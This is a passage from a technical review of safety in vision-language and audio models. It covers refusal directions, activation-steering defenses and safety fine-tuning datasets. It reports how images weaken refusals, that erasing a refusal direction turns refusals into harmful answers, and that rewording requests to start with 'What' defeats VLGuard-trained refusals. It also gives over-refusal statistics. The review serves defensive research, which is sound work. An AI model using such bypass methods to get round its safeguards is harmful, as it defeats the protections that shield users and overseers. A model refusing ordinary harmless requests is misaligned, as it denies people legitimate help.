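| The model identifies the picture after the early lookup | Only the typed question fails | Both fail if the routes have joined |
| The two routes use different components in the same layers | Mostly the typed question fails | Both fail as far as they share components |

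The unlearning studies changed many layers at once, so they test these predictions only indirectly. In UNLINK-VL, Liu and colleagues found that only a fifth to a third of the effect of text-based unlearning carried over to pictures, which is hard to reconcile with full sharing. Full sharing could still hold if training broke the path from the written name to the shared state but left the lookup intact. The model could then no longer connect the name to the person, and would fail on every typed question about them. UNLINK-VL can't rule this out, because its training is meant to remove whole subjects rather than single facts.

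The timing account explains the asymmetry. Training on written passages can work by changing the early lookup, which pictures bypass. Training on pictures has to change something later, and typed questions pass through the later layers too. However, the evidence for late identification comes from LLaVA, while the UNLINK-VL figures above come from Qwen3-VL. The earlier Qwen2.5-VL identified pictures early and used the same layers for both kinds of question. Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL also did almost as well on UNLINK-VL's image questions as on the text questions, so its route from pictures to facts worked well, yet the text-based edits left that route mostly intact.

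Separate components fit this result better, and they may even explain the asymmetry. In the experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, the text tasks needed about 7 percent of the model's components and the picture tasks about 15 percent. If 18 percent is taken as the overlap $o$ of the two complete sets, then

$$\frac{o}{7+15-o}=0.18,\qquad o\approx 3.4$$

Editing every component that text uses would change $3.4/15$, or about 22 percent, of the components that pictures use. Editing every component that pictures use would change $3.4/7$, or about 48 percent, of those that text uses. The average shares that carried over in UNLINK-VL were 28 and 62 percent, which have almost the same ratio. This could be a coincidence, because the component counts come from different models and tasks, and damage needn't be proportional to the number of components changed. Still, partial overlap alone can make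 transfer stronger in one direction.

Wen and colleagues' results also favor separate routes, since after unlearning with written descriptions, Gemma-3-4B could mostly still recall from photographs the names it had learned that way. The larger Gemma-3-12B identifies pictures early, so early identification doesn't seem to guarantee that an edit carries over. Other changes may carry over with less shared representation. In the music experiment, most of the damage done through text also appeared with sound, and a refusal might depend on a single direction common to many requests. Balaji and colleagues found that some blocks of layers contribute more than others to the transfer of refusals, so the location of an edit probably matters for refusals too.

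Reasoning models should behave differently from models that answer at once. If a model shown a picture of Taylor Swift first writes "This is Taylor Swift" and then recalls her birthplace, it uses the route that text-based unlearning has changed, so it should fail about as often as when the question gives her name. Researchers could test this by asking an unlearned model to answer immediately in one run and to name the person first in another. If the model gives the birthplace only when it answers immediately, the picture must have its own route to the fact.

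## Refusal as an internal direction that text and images share

A model can refuse many different requests in the same way, so refusal may depend on something much simpler than a stored fact does. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models that accept only text and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. Erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests while leaving their other abilities mostly intact, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be harmful.

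### Scoring an input by its projection

Researchers compute the direction from two sets of text requests, some that the model refuses and some that it accepts. They usually record the activation at the last position of the input, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. With $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the average activation on refused requests and $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ for the average on accepted ones, the refusal direction at a given layer is

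$$d=\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{acc}},\qquad \hat d=\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

The second step scales the direction to length 1. The score for a new input with activation $h$ is the projection $\langle h,\hat d\rangle$, which measures how far $h$ extends toward refusal. Adding a positive multiple of $\hat d$ to $h$ steers the model toward refusing, and subtracting $\langle h,\hat d\rangle\,\hat d$ removes the direction from $h$.

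What a refusal direction represents depends on the examples used to compute it. Harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse, so a direction computed from them may reflect harm, refusal or both. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes later work that separated the two and found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety and over missing abilities. However, steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Treating refusal as a single direction is therefore a simplification, but a useful one for controlling a model.

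### How adding an image can weaken refusals

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful typed requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the requests when they came as text alone and to 61.5 percent when each came with a harmless photograph. With blank images the rate was 56.9 percent, so the content of the photographs can't have been the main cause.

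The explanation they propose is that an image shifts the activations away from the region where the backbone's safety training works. In their plots, the activations for inputs with an image formed a separate group from those for text alone. Their correction, CMRM, estimates the shift with a meaningless image and reverses it while the model is running:

$$h^*=h_o+\alpha\,(h_t-h_c)$$

$h_o$ is the activation for the original image and request, $h_t$ is the activation for the request alone, and $h_c$ is the activation for the request with the meaningless image. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the whole estimated shift. CMRM can compute the difference for each request or use its main direction over a whole dataset. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the same harmful requests.

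| Model | Text alone | With photograph | CMRM, one shift for the dataset | CMRM, separate shift per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 4.1 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction for each request lowered scores by about two points on each of two tests of general ability. It worked best when applied to every layer. In a separate test, correcting all 32 layers left 4.3 percent of answers unsafe, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9 percent.

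These results support the claim that an image interferes with refusals of harmful words. They are weak evidence about harmful images, because the harm was in the text. If the original image is blank, $h_o$ and $h_c$ are about the same, so the formula with $\alpha=1$ gives roughly $h_t$, the text-only activation, and the correction is close to hiding the image from the model.

An independent comparison confirms that the direction of the shift matters. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested requests that the models refused as text. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 15.9 percent of these requests when they came with a jailbreak image. Subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images at a single layer raised the refusal rate to 61.9 percent, while subtracting a random vector of the same length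 left it at 15.9 percent. Across five models, with three layers tested in each, subtracting the image shift clearly worked better than subtracting a random vector in 13 of 15 cases.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Yin and colleagues found that refusals rose by 41 points on average when they checked for typical refusal words at the start of an answer, but by only 8 points when a language model judged the answers. That judge already counted 81 to 95 percent of the original answers as refusals. The best method also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-VL, a text instruction to ignore the image gave the best balance of safety and general ability.

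Harmless and harmful images shifted the activations in much the same direction in all 15 cases, so this part of the shift mostly reflects the presence of an image. The image's content still seems to have some influence. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to harmful images. As the noise hid more of the content, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fewer of the accompanying harmful requests, and its activations moved less along the direction from refused requests to answered ones.

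Wei and colleagues argue that the model still recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Many of its harmful answers included a warning, and simple classifiers could separate the activations for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests. The warnings are the better evidence, because a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. However, in the main tests the harmful content was again in the typed text, so they don't show that the model would recognize it in a picture.

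### Training image activations to resemble captions

A developer can instead try to prevent the mismatch while the model is learning to process images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) began by measuring the mismatch on 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, blood and pornography, with captions describing them. LLaVA-1.6 avoided a toxic response for 12 to 52 percent of the captions, depending on the subject, but for at most 2 percent of the images. At the layers where harmful text began to make words such as "sorry" more likely, the model's activations for an image and its caption were much less similar than CLIP's embeddings of the same pair.

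Their method, TGA, adds a term to the ordinary training loss that pulls the two together. Each training image comes with a caption written by another model and a related text retrieved from a large collection. If $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ are the average activations for the image, caption and related text at layer $j$, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}=\sum_j\left(-\cos(I_j,C_j)+\log\left[1+e^{\cos(R_j,C_j)-\cos(I_j,C_j)}\right]\right)$$

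The first part rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second adds a penalty that grows when the related text is closer to the caption than the image is. Xu and colleagues trained on the usual LLaVA images, with no examples of refusing harmful images.

The resulting model avoided a toxic response to 21 percent of the harmful images, an unweighted average over seven subjects. The figure was 1 percent for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone, and 13 percent for the text-based unlearning of Chakraborty and colleagues. The backbone alone avoided a toxic response to 34 percent of the captions, so TGA carried over much of the backbone's rather weak safety ability to images. Scores on general image tests stayed about the same.

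Some of the improvement came from text that TGA retrieves and adds to the prompt when the model answers. The collection it retrieves from includes 5,000 toxic passages. But the trained model did better than LLaVA-1.5 even without the retrieved text, and giving such text to LLaVA-1.5 made little difference, so closer alignment probably explains at least part of the improvement.

### Correcting for the presence of an image

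D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text could make models refuse harmful images without further training. They computed the direction from 100 malicious and 100 ordinary typed instructions, keeping only the malicious ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones it accepted. They then asked three models to caption safe and unsafe images, and strengthened each image's existing projection onto this direction. At most layers, this made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones. At some layers, the models refused nearly everything, including 96.4 percent of safe images at layer 10 of Gemma3.

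The cause was that image activations pointed toward refusal whether or not the image was harmful. D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), removes the part that comes from the mere presence of an image. It shows the model randomly colored images, which have no harmful content, and subtracts their average activation $\mu_{\text{neu}}$:

$$h_c=h-\mu_{\text{neu}}$$

An invented two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the refusal direction is $(1,0)$, so the projection is the first coordinate, and the average for the colored images is $(3,1)$.

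| Image | Activation | Projection before centering | Centered activation | Projection after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | $(2.5,\,1.2)$ | 2.5 | $(-0.5,\,0.2)$ | −0.5 |
| Harmful | $(4,\,1)$ | 4 | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 |

Before centering, both images have a positive projection, so steering would push both toward refusal. Centering moves the zero point between the two projections, so only the harmful image's projection stays positive. The difference between them is still 1.5, so centering adds no information about harm.

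MARS uses that zero point as a gate. It steers an image only if the centered projection is positive:

$$s=\max\left(0,\langle h_c,\hat d\rangle\right)\hat d$$

The harmless image gets $s=(0,0)$ and stays where it is. For the harmful image, MARS chooses the size of the step from the distance $r$ to the nearer of the two text averages, after centering those as well:

$$r=\min\left(\|h_c-\mu_{\text{acc}}\|,\|h_c-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|\right),\qquad \bar h=h+\frac{r}{\|s\|}\,s$$

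Suppose the centered average is $(3,0)$ for refused text and $(-2,0)$ for accepted text. The harmful image at $(1,0)$ is 2 units from the refused average and 3 from the accepted one, so $r=2$. MARS moves the image's original activation from $(4,1)$ to $(6,1)$, which is $(3,0)$ after centering, the same as the average for refused text. D'Incà and colleagues limit the step this way to keep the activation within the range the model normally produces. In more than two dimensions, the shifted activation won't usually land on an average.

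Dividing by $\|s\|$ means that the strength of the projection doesn't affect the length of the step. An image with a centered activation of $(0.1,0)$ would move 2.1 units, slightly more than the clearly harmful image. A harmless image that falls just on the wrong side of zero therefore takes a full-length step toward refusal, which may explain some of the over-refusal in the results.

MARS also has to choose a layer, and it does this without harmful images. It gives each layer three scores, using the original text requests and a second set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones:

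- the cosine similarity between the refusal directions from the two sets
- the share of requests in the second set that lie closer to the correct average, harmful or harmless
- the average distance of the harmless requests from the midpoint between refusal and acceptance, measured toward acceptance

MARS rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, adds them and picks the layer with the highest total. The chosen layer was between 22 and 26 in all five models. MARS steers only while the model produces the first token of its answer, since that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

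### Results and over-refusal on five models

In the main test, the models were prompted to caption safe and unsafe images from the ViSU collection. Another benchmark, HADES, paired harmful images with a neutral instruction to explain how to perform the activity shown. The table gives percentages before and after MARS. MMMU tests general knowledge and reasoning with images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | HADES requests refused | MMMU accuracy |
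|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

MARS made all five models refuse many more unsafe images, and Qwen3-VL wrongly refused few safe ones. The HADES images contain written cues, so some of the increase may come from the models reading those cues. ViSU is a better test of depicted harm, although refusing to describe a violent photograph isn't always the right response.

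The method also raised refusals on videos paired with harmless questions, from 28.8 to 88.2 percent on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent on InternVL3.5.

Centering was essential on some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2 percent of the safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9 percent. Eight colored images gave nearly the same results as 128. Removing the gate hardly changed the refusals but lowered accuracy by up to about two points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

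The steered InternVL3.5's refusal rate of 10.3 percent on safe images would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 1 in 100 images were unsafe, then out of 10,000 images the model would refuse about 70 unsafe ones and 1,020 safe ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals would be wrong. Qwen3.5 refused very few safe images but lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU.

The refusal figures count any answer that contains a typical refusal phrase. D'Incà and colleagues also used a version of Llama Guard to judge whether the answers on HADES were safe. For InternVL3.5, steering raised the share of safe answers from 62.6 to 79.8 percent, a much smaller increase than in refusals. Many of the original answers were evidently harmless without being refusals. The steered model refused 88.3 percent of the requests, which is more than the share of answers rated safe, so Llama Guard rated at least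 some of the refusals as unsafe.

### Risky pairs of images and text

Steering can also affect composed requests, whose danger appears only when the model combines image and text. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 200 such requests that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered unsafely. In 37 percent of them, the answer did not address the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63 percent, it addressed that part but not the danger. For example, the model identified a firearm and then explained how to swap its parts.

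Xiao and colleagues computed a direction from the average activation on harmful text that the model refused ($\mu_{\text{HT}}$) and the average on risky image-text pairs that it had answered ($\mu_{\text{CM}}$):

$$v=\mu_{\text{HT}}-\mu_{\text{CM}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations for the risky pairs made the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal, at many layers of both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It generally made refusals of harmless pairs more likely too, but at certain layers, such as layer 16 of Qwen3-VL, the effect on risky pairs was much larger. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything, so this difference is more informative than the increase in refusals alone.

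They then developed this into a defense called SRT. It starts from the layer and position where the two effects differ most, then trains the direction while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training is meant to preserve the effect on risky pairs and minimize any change on harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses before and after SRT on two kinds of request it wasn't trained on.

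| Model | Harmless text and image, risky together (SIUO) | Harmless text with a harmful image (HoliSafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 → 19.8 | 92.5 → 64.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 → 23.4 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 → 41.3 | 92.2 → 59.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 → 31.1 | 99.8 → 90.7 |

SRT also raised the share of Qwen3-VL's answers on SIUO that were both safe and helpful from 38.2 to 69.9 percent, so most of the improvement wasn't just refusal. But the models still gave unsafe responses to most of the harmful images in HoliSafe. The best reported result, a fall from 34.1 to 1.5 percent on VLSBench, is less informative because 300 of the training examples came from that benchmark.

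SRT needs risky image-text pairs both to compute its direction and to train it, so it is weaker evidence than MARS that text alone is enough.

### Refusal without a loss of knowledge

MARS gives good evidence that text and images share a usable signal for refusal. It was trained without harmful images, yet it steered far more of them than safe ones. The activations must therefore have already contained information that separated the two, and the text direction must have picked it out. But Molmo2 refused only 0.2 percent of unsafe images before steering, so this signal may play little part in how the model normally handles images, even though researchers can read and strengthen it.

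Removing a direction is a better test of whether a model relies on it. Foo and Lee (2026) did this with speech in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They computed one refusal direction from typed requests and another from spoken ones, then erased each while Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken requests. Erasing the text direction reduced the model's tendency to refuse, measured at the first token of its answer, 99 percent as much as erasing the speech direction did. In the reverse test, on typed requests, erasing the speech direction had 73 percent of the text direction's effect. Speech is an easier case than images because the recordings contained the same words as the text. But erasing the direction still had three quarters of its usual effect when the recordings were of reworded requests.

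Their results also show why it is risky to infer that a model uses a signal because a classifier can detect it. At layer 8, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable along the direction, but erasing the direction there had only about one seventieth of the effect of erasing it at layer 16.

The shared signal may not represent harm. Foo and Lee had found their direction by comparing natural harmful requests with harmless ones written from templates. When they used naturally worded harmless requests instead, the effect of erasing the direction fell by three quarters, so the original direction partly reflected the form of the requests. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) found a direction that increased refusals of harmless questions the image couldn't answer, such as questions about something it didn't show. A model can therefore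 move toward refusal without detecting harm.

None of this shows that a model has lost harmful knowledge. CMRM, MARS and SRT leave the weights unchanged, and anyone who runs the model without the added step gets the original behavior back, which is called suppression in the terms used for removed facts. Even a refusal that the model learned in training can hide a complete answer. When Foo and Lee erased the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni, 75 percent of its refusals of harmful spoken requests turned into harmful answers. The same kind of edit changed none of DeSTA2.5's refusals, although it weakened that model's lean toward refusal by a similar amount. DeSTA2.5 may have lacked the knowledge, but its refusals were also stronger to begin with, so the edit may have been too weak to bring out the answers.

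## Safety training with text, with images and sound, or with both

Unlike steering, safety training changes the model's weights. Developers can train the model on typed harmful requests, on harmful requests that combine text with an image or recording, or on a mixture of the two. In modality-specific safety training, all the harmful requests take the same form.

Typed requests are the easiest to collect. D'Incà and colleagues say they took their refusal direction from text partly because unsafe multimodal data is hard to collect. But automation has made image examples much easier to produce. VLGuard, a 2024 dataset, combines images from existing collections with questions and answers written by GPT-4V. Later datasets have tens of thousands of examples, and models did most of the writing and grading. A model trained on this data can therefore pick up those models' mistakes about what is harmful.

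### VLGuard and the refusals that image training weakened

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that learning to process images had weakened a language model's existing refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5 percent of the unsafe typed questions in the XSTest benchmark, while the language model it was built on answered 9.5 percent. Some of LLaVA's training examples were harmful, but retraining it without the ones a classifier flagged lowered the figure only to 22.5 percent.

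They then built VLGuard to repair the damage. Its training set has 977 harmful images, each with one question and a safe answer, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one safe and one unsafe request. They trained LLaVA on this set and 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training data, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. For comparison, they replaced VLGuard with an existing set of written refusals and kept the ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

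| Safety training | Typed jailbreaks | Harmful text with a harmless image | Harmful images | Pictures of harmful text (FigStep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Written refusals | 8.9 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 87.0 |
| VLGuard | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Training on written refusals worked against typed jailbreaks and almost nothing else. Balaji and colleagues later got nearly complete transfer from text to FigStep on LLaVA-1.5, so this result is weaker evidence for image training than it looks. The harm in the third column is in the typed words, so training on written refusals should have worked there too. It may have failed because the model learned to answer whenever there is an image. Most of the 5,000 ordinary examples probably had an image and a helpful answer, while every refusal came without an image. This could explain why the results differ, but Balaji and colleagues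 also used gradient ascent, so the loss may explain some of the difference.

Training on VLGuard made LLaVA answer fewer harmless requests. It answered 91.2 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, before the training and 41.6 percent after Zong and colleagues trained it on VLGuard alone. When they added the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered 80.8 percent. Its scores on general image tests hardly changed.

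Other models lost more helpfulness. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), the same recipe made InternVL2-8B noticeably less helpful, but not LLaVA. The paper says LLaVA stayed helpful because of the ordinary examples, which came from its own training data. According to figures cited in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised the share of harmless requests it refused on the MOSSBench test from 21 to 95 percent.

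### Words that became cues for refusal

The wording of the training questions explains some of this caution. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, counted the first words of VLGuard's questions. More than 80 percent of the safe ones began with "what," while "share" appeared only in unsafe ones.

A LLaVA model trained on VLGuard refused nearly all of the dataset's unsafe test requests. When the researchers reworded each request once to begin with "What," 29 percent succeeded. Over half succeeded with three or more such rewordings per request, and the rate approached 90 percent with more attempts. Other rewordings remained ineffective. Starting a harmless request with "Share" could also make the model refuse it. The model had learned a shortcut from the text, even though every example in VLGuard has an image.

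Chen and colleagues recommend unlearning instead, because it pushes the model away from harmful answers without teaching it to associate particular words with refusal. In their tests, models trained with the unlearning methods NPO and RMU resisted the rewording better and refused fewer harmless requests.

However, unlearning can also change how a model answers a question when the image is harmless. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 harmful images and 600 ordinary ones, with 28,800 question-answer pairs, and made LLaVA-1.5 unlearn its own harmful answers. They then paired the same questions with harmless images, and the model should have answered these normally. Their remedy, prompt decoupling, adds such harmless pairs to the training, with the original model's answers as targets. The table gives results for the 7B model, in percent except for the general ability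 score.

| Method | Harmful answers to new harmful pairs | Refusals of those pairs | Same questions refused with harmless images | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 26.1 |
| Gradient difference with decoupling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 28.0 | 50.7 |
| Preference optimization | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.7 |
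| Preference optimization with decoupling | 0.2 | 99.7 | 30.3 | 64.4 |

Without decoupling, models trained with any of these methods could not use the image to tell a harmless request from a harmful one. The fourth column probably counts more than refusals, because models trained with gradient ascent or gradient difference never refused a harmful pair. Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the output of such models as meaningless, and meaningless answers to harmless questions may also have counted as failures.

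Preference optimization, which trains the model to give set refusals, preserved general ability best, but those refusals are evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Even with decoupling, the model still refused about three in ten harmless pairs.

### The same question with a different image

More data doesn't solve the problem if the text still reveals the danger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, built a far larger dataset of 100,788 examples, each with a question, an image, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Gemini wrote three questions per image, 12 models answered them, and GPT-4V chose between the answers.

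After DPO on this data, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses on the dataset's own test fell from 44.2 percent to zero. On MM-SafetyBench, a separate collection of harmful requests with and without images, attack success fell from 20.5 to 0.6 percent. Training on a thousand examples lowered these rates only to 26.0 and 18.8 percent, while training on ten thousand lowered them to 0.4 and 2.5 percent. The model's general ability didn't fall significantly.

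Zhang and colleagues also report a drop from 98.1 percent to zero on typed requests from AdvBench. But Zong and colleagues measured 6.5 percent on the same collection for LLaVA-1.5-7B without added safety training. Differences in prompting or judging must account for most of the gap between 98.1 and 6.5 percent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The images in SPA-VL matter less than one would expect. In *ContraSafe-VL* (October 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues had a model rate the safety of SPA-VL's requests from 1 to 5. The average was 2.79 for the text alone and 2.95 with the images. These averages could hide changes in opposite directions, but they suggest that a model could learn most of SPA-VL's refusals from the text.

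Their own dataset has 53,101 examples, including 10,115 pairs in which the same question comes with two images, one that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. One question asks how to configure attachments to shoot a group of people from a distance, which is harmless with a picture of a camera and dangerous with one of a rifle. They made the second image by editing the first, and they edited in both directions, safe to unsafe and unsafe to safe, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the right answer.

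Training combines ordinary DPO with a second loss that compares images. If $m$ is the image that fits the answer and $m'$ is the other image, the second loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_m-s_{m'})\big)$$

As in DPO, $s_m$ measures how much more likely the answer is under the model being trained than under the frozen copy when the question comes with image $m$. Both terms have the same question and answer, so the model can lower this loss only by using the image.

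Wu and colleagues compared the result with training on SPA-VL and two other preference datasets, Safe RLHF-V and MM-RLHF. Every run started from a model they had already fine-tuned on part of their own data. Safety is the average percentage of harmless responses on eight tests, and ability is the average score on three general tests.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B: safety | Ability | Qwen3-VL-8B: safety | Ability |
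|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 | 46.9 | 92.0 | 66.3 |
| First fine-tuning only | 87.1 | 46.7 | 90.5 | 64.6 |
| MM-RLHF | 95.5 | 46.4 | 93.0 | 62.3 |
| SPA-VL | 93.8 | 45.7 | 95.3 | 62.3 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 | 46.4 | 94.8 | 63.3 |
| ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 | 46.0 | 96.4 | 65.7 |

ContraSafe-VL was the safest method on both models, though only by one to three points. On Qwen3-VL, its clearer advantage was in ability, which fell by half a point, compared with three or four points for the other methods. The trained Qwen2-VL refused an average of 6.3 percent of harmless requests. Leaving out the image pairs and the loss that uses them gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal.

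The comparison favors the new dataset in some ways, because only its run used the second loss and the model that graded safety had also helped label the training requests. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. Wu and colleagues rated 80.1 percent of the original Qwen2-VL's responses on VLSBench as safe, whereas Hu and colleagues, who required a refusal or a warning, counted only 13.8 percent.

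Other recent datasets cover more complicated requests. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes MINT-Safe, which has 11,270 dialogues with several images each, plus 500 refusal examples. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes MIS, which pairs multi-image requests with answers that include reasoning, meant to keep models from simply refusing.

### "Words Before Pixels"

A model can also learn about a visible danger from a written description of it. *Words Before Pixels* turned each unlearning example into three versions: the original image with its question, a one-sentence caption with the question, and the image without the specific question. The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B, with data from VLGuard and a collection of COVID memes. The training objective was NPO plus a term that preserves the model's behavior on examples to be retained.

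For VLGuard, the researchers measured how often the model refused a request or gave an irrelevant answer. This should happen often for unsafe requests and rarely for safe ones. The table shows some of the 68 mixtures they tried on LLaVA, as well as two runs of equal size.

| Examples used for unlearning | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly (%) | Safe requests refused or answered irrelevantly (%) |
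|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 image and text | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 text only | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 500 image and text, 500 text only | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| 500 image and text, 1,000 text only | 97.5 | 35.1 |
| 341 image and text | 32.6 | 19.0 |
| 341 image only | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| 341 text only | 47.6 | 23.5 |

With the same amount of training data, captions suppressed unsafe answers better than the original pairs did. The researchers argue that because the unwanted behavior is verbal, a caption that states the danger in words gives the model a more direct signal about what to avoid. They kept some image examples in the mixture because training on text alone can weaken the model's use of images.

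The largest effect in the table calls for more caution. The mixture that reached 97.5 percent had 1,500 examples, and the model was trained on them one at a time in a single pass, so more examples also meant more training steps. With 1,000 examples in total, the even mixture did worse than text alone. The best mixture also disrupted more than a third of safe requests. In another comparison, with 441 examples in each run, a mostly text mixture scored 21 points higher than a mostly paired one on unsafe requests, but it also scored 14.5 points higher on safe requests. Much of the gain therefore came from a general tendency to refuse or go off topic.

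The image-only result is weak evidence about the value of images for safety training, because the target outputs in that version were descriptions of the pictures. It therefore trained the model not to describe an image, while the other versions trained it not to give a harmful answer.

The meme experiment gives better evidence for mixing. The researchers taught LLaVA to sort memes into three levels of harm, then made it unlearn one group. Its accuracy on that group was still 81.0 percent after unlearning with 250 paired examples and 71.4 percent after unlearning with 250 text examples. A mix of 50 paired and 150 text examples lowered it to 22.7 percent, so a larger number of examples can't explain the drop. But guessing among three labels would give about 33 percent, so the model was partly avoiding the right label. Accuracy on the retained memes was also lower after mixed training, at 68.8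 percent compared with 77.8 percent after paired training.

The study's method, ModRoute, chooses which examples to turn into text. For each image example, it calculates how sensitive the training loss $\ell$ is to the pixels $v_{i,k}$:

$$G_i=\frac{1}{|v_i|}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_{i,k}}\right|$$

A high score means that the example would strongly affect the part of the model that handles images. ModRoute replaces the highest-scoring fraction $\gamma$ of examples with captions, leaves the rest unchanged, and recalculates the scores as the model changes. It does the same for the examples to be retained. This is meant to keep the information about what to suppress while doing less damage to image processing.

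When ModRoute selected half the examples for conversion, LLaVA refused 97.6 percent of VLGuard's unsafe requests or answered them irrelevantly. The figure was 49.0 percent when a random half was converted and 46.3 percent when every example was. Across five runs in each of 12 settings, covering both models and both datasets, ModRoute's average score was always higher than that of random choice, and the difference was statistically significant in eight settings. When three quarters of the examples were converted, random choice sometimes did about as well.

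Again, the safety gain came with over-refusal. LLaVA refused or gave irrelevant answers to 30.5 percent of safe requests, about three times the original rate. The combined score used to rank the methods gives unsafe requests a weight of 0.6 and each of two measures of safe behavior a weight of 0.2, so it favors methods that improve safety even if they refuse more safe requests. A developer of a consumer assistant might well choose different weights.

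### Choosing between text and images

The best argument for safety training with text is that the language backbone generates every answer and can learn from text examples that are easy to produce and cover many kinds of harm. But text data that doesn't describe images can't teach the model about dangers that appear only in images. On VLSBench, LLaVA models trained with text still gave unsafe responses to most requests involving such dangers.

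Captions partly answer this objection. A developer could describe dangerous scenes in writing without possessing the pictures, which would be useful where the images are illegal. However, *Words Before Pixels* used captions of real images, and it predicts that faces, artistic styles and fine visual details will need more training with images. Relying on text is also risky because most of the text-only methods that CLEAR tested on fictional authors had no visible effect on image questions.

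Safety training with images can cover visible dangers, but VLGuard and SafeEraser show that the model may instead learn to react to a word or a question. Training on the same question with both safe and unsafe images helped in SafeEraser and ContraSafe-VL, although it makes the data harder to collect because each question has to work with both kinds of image.

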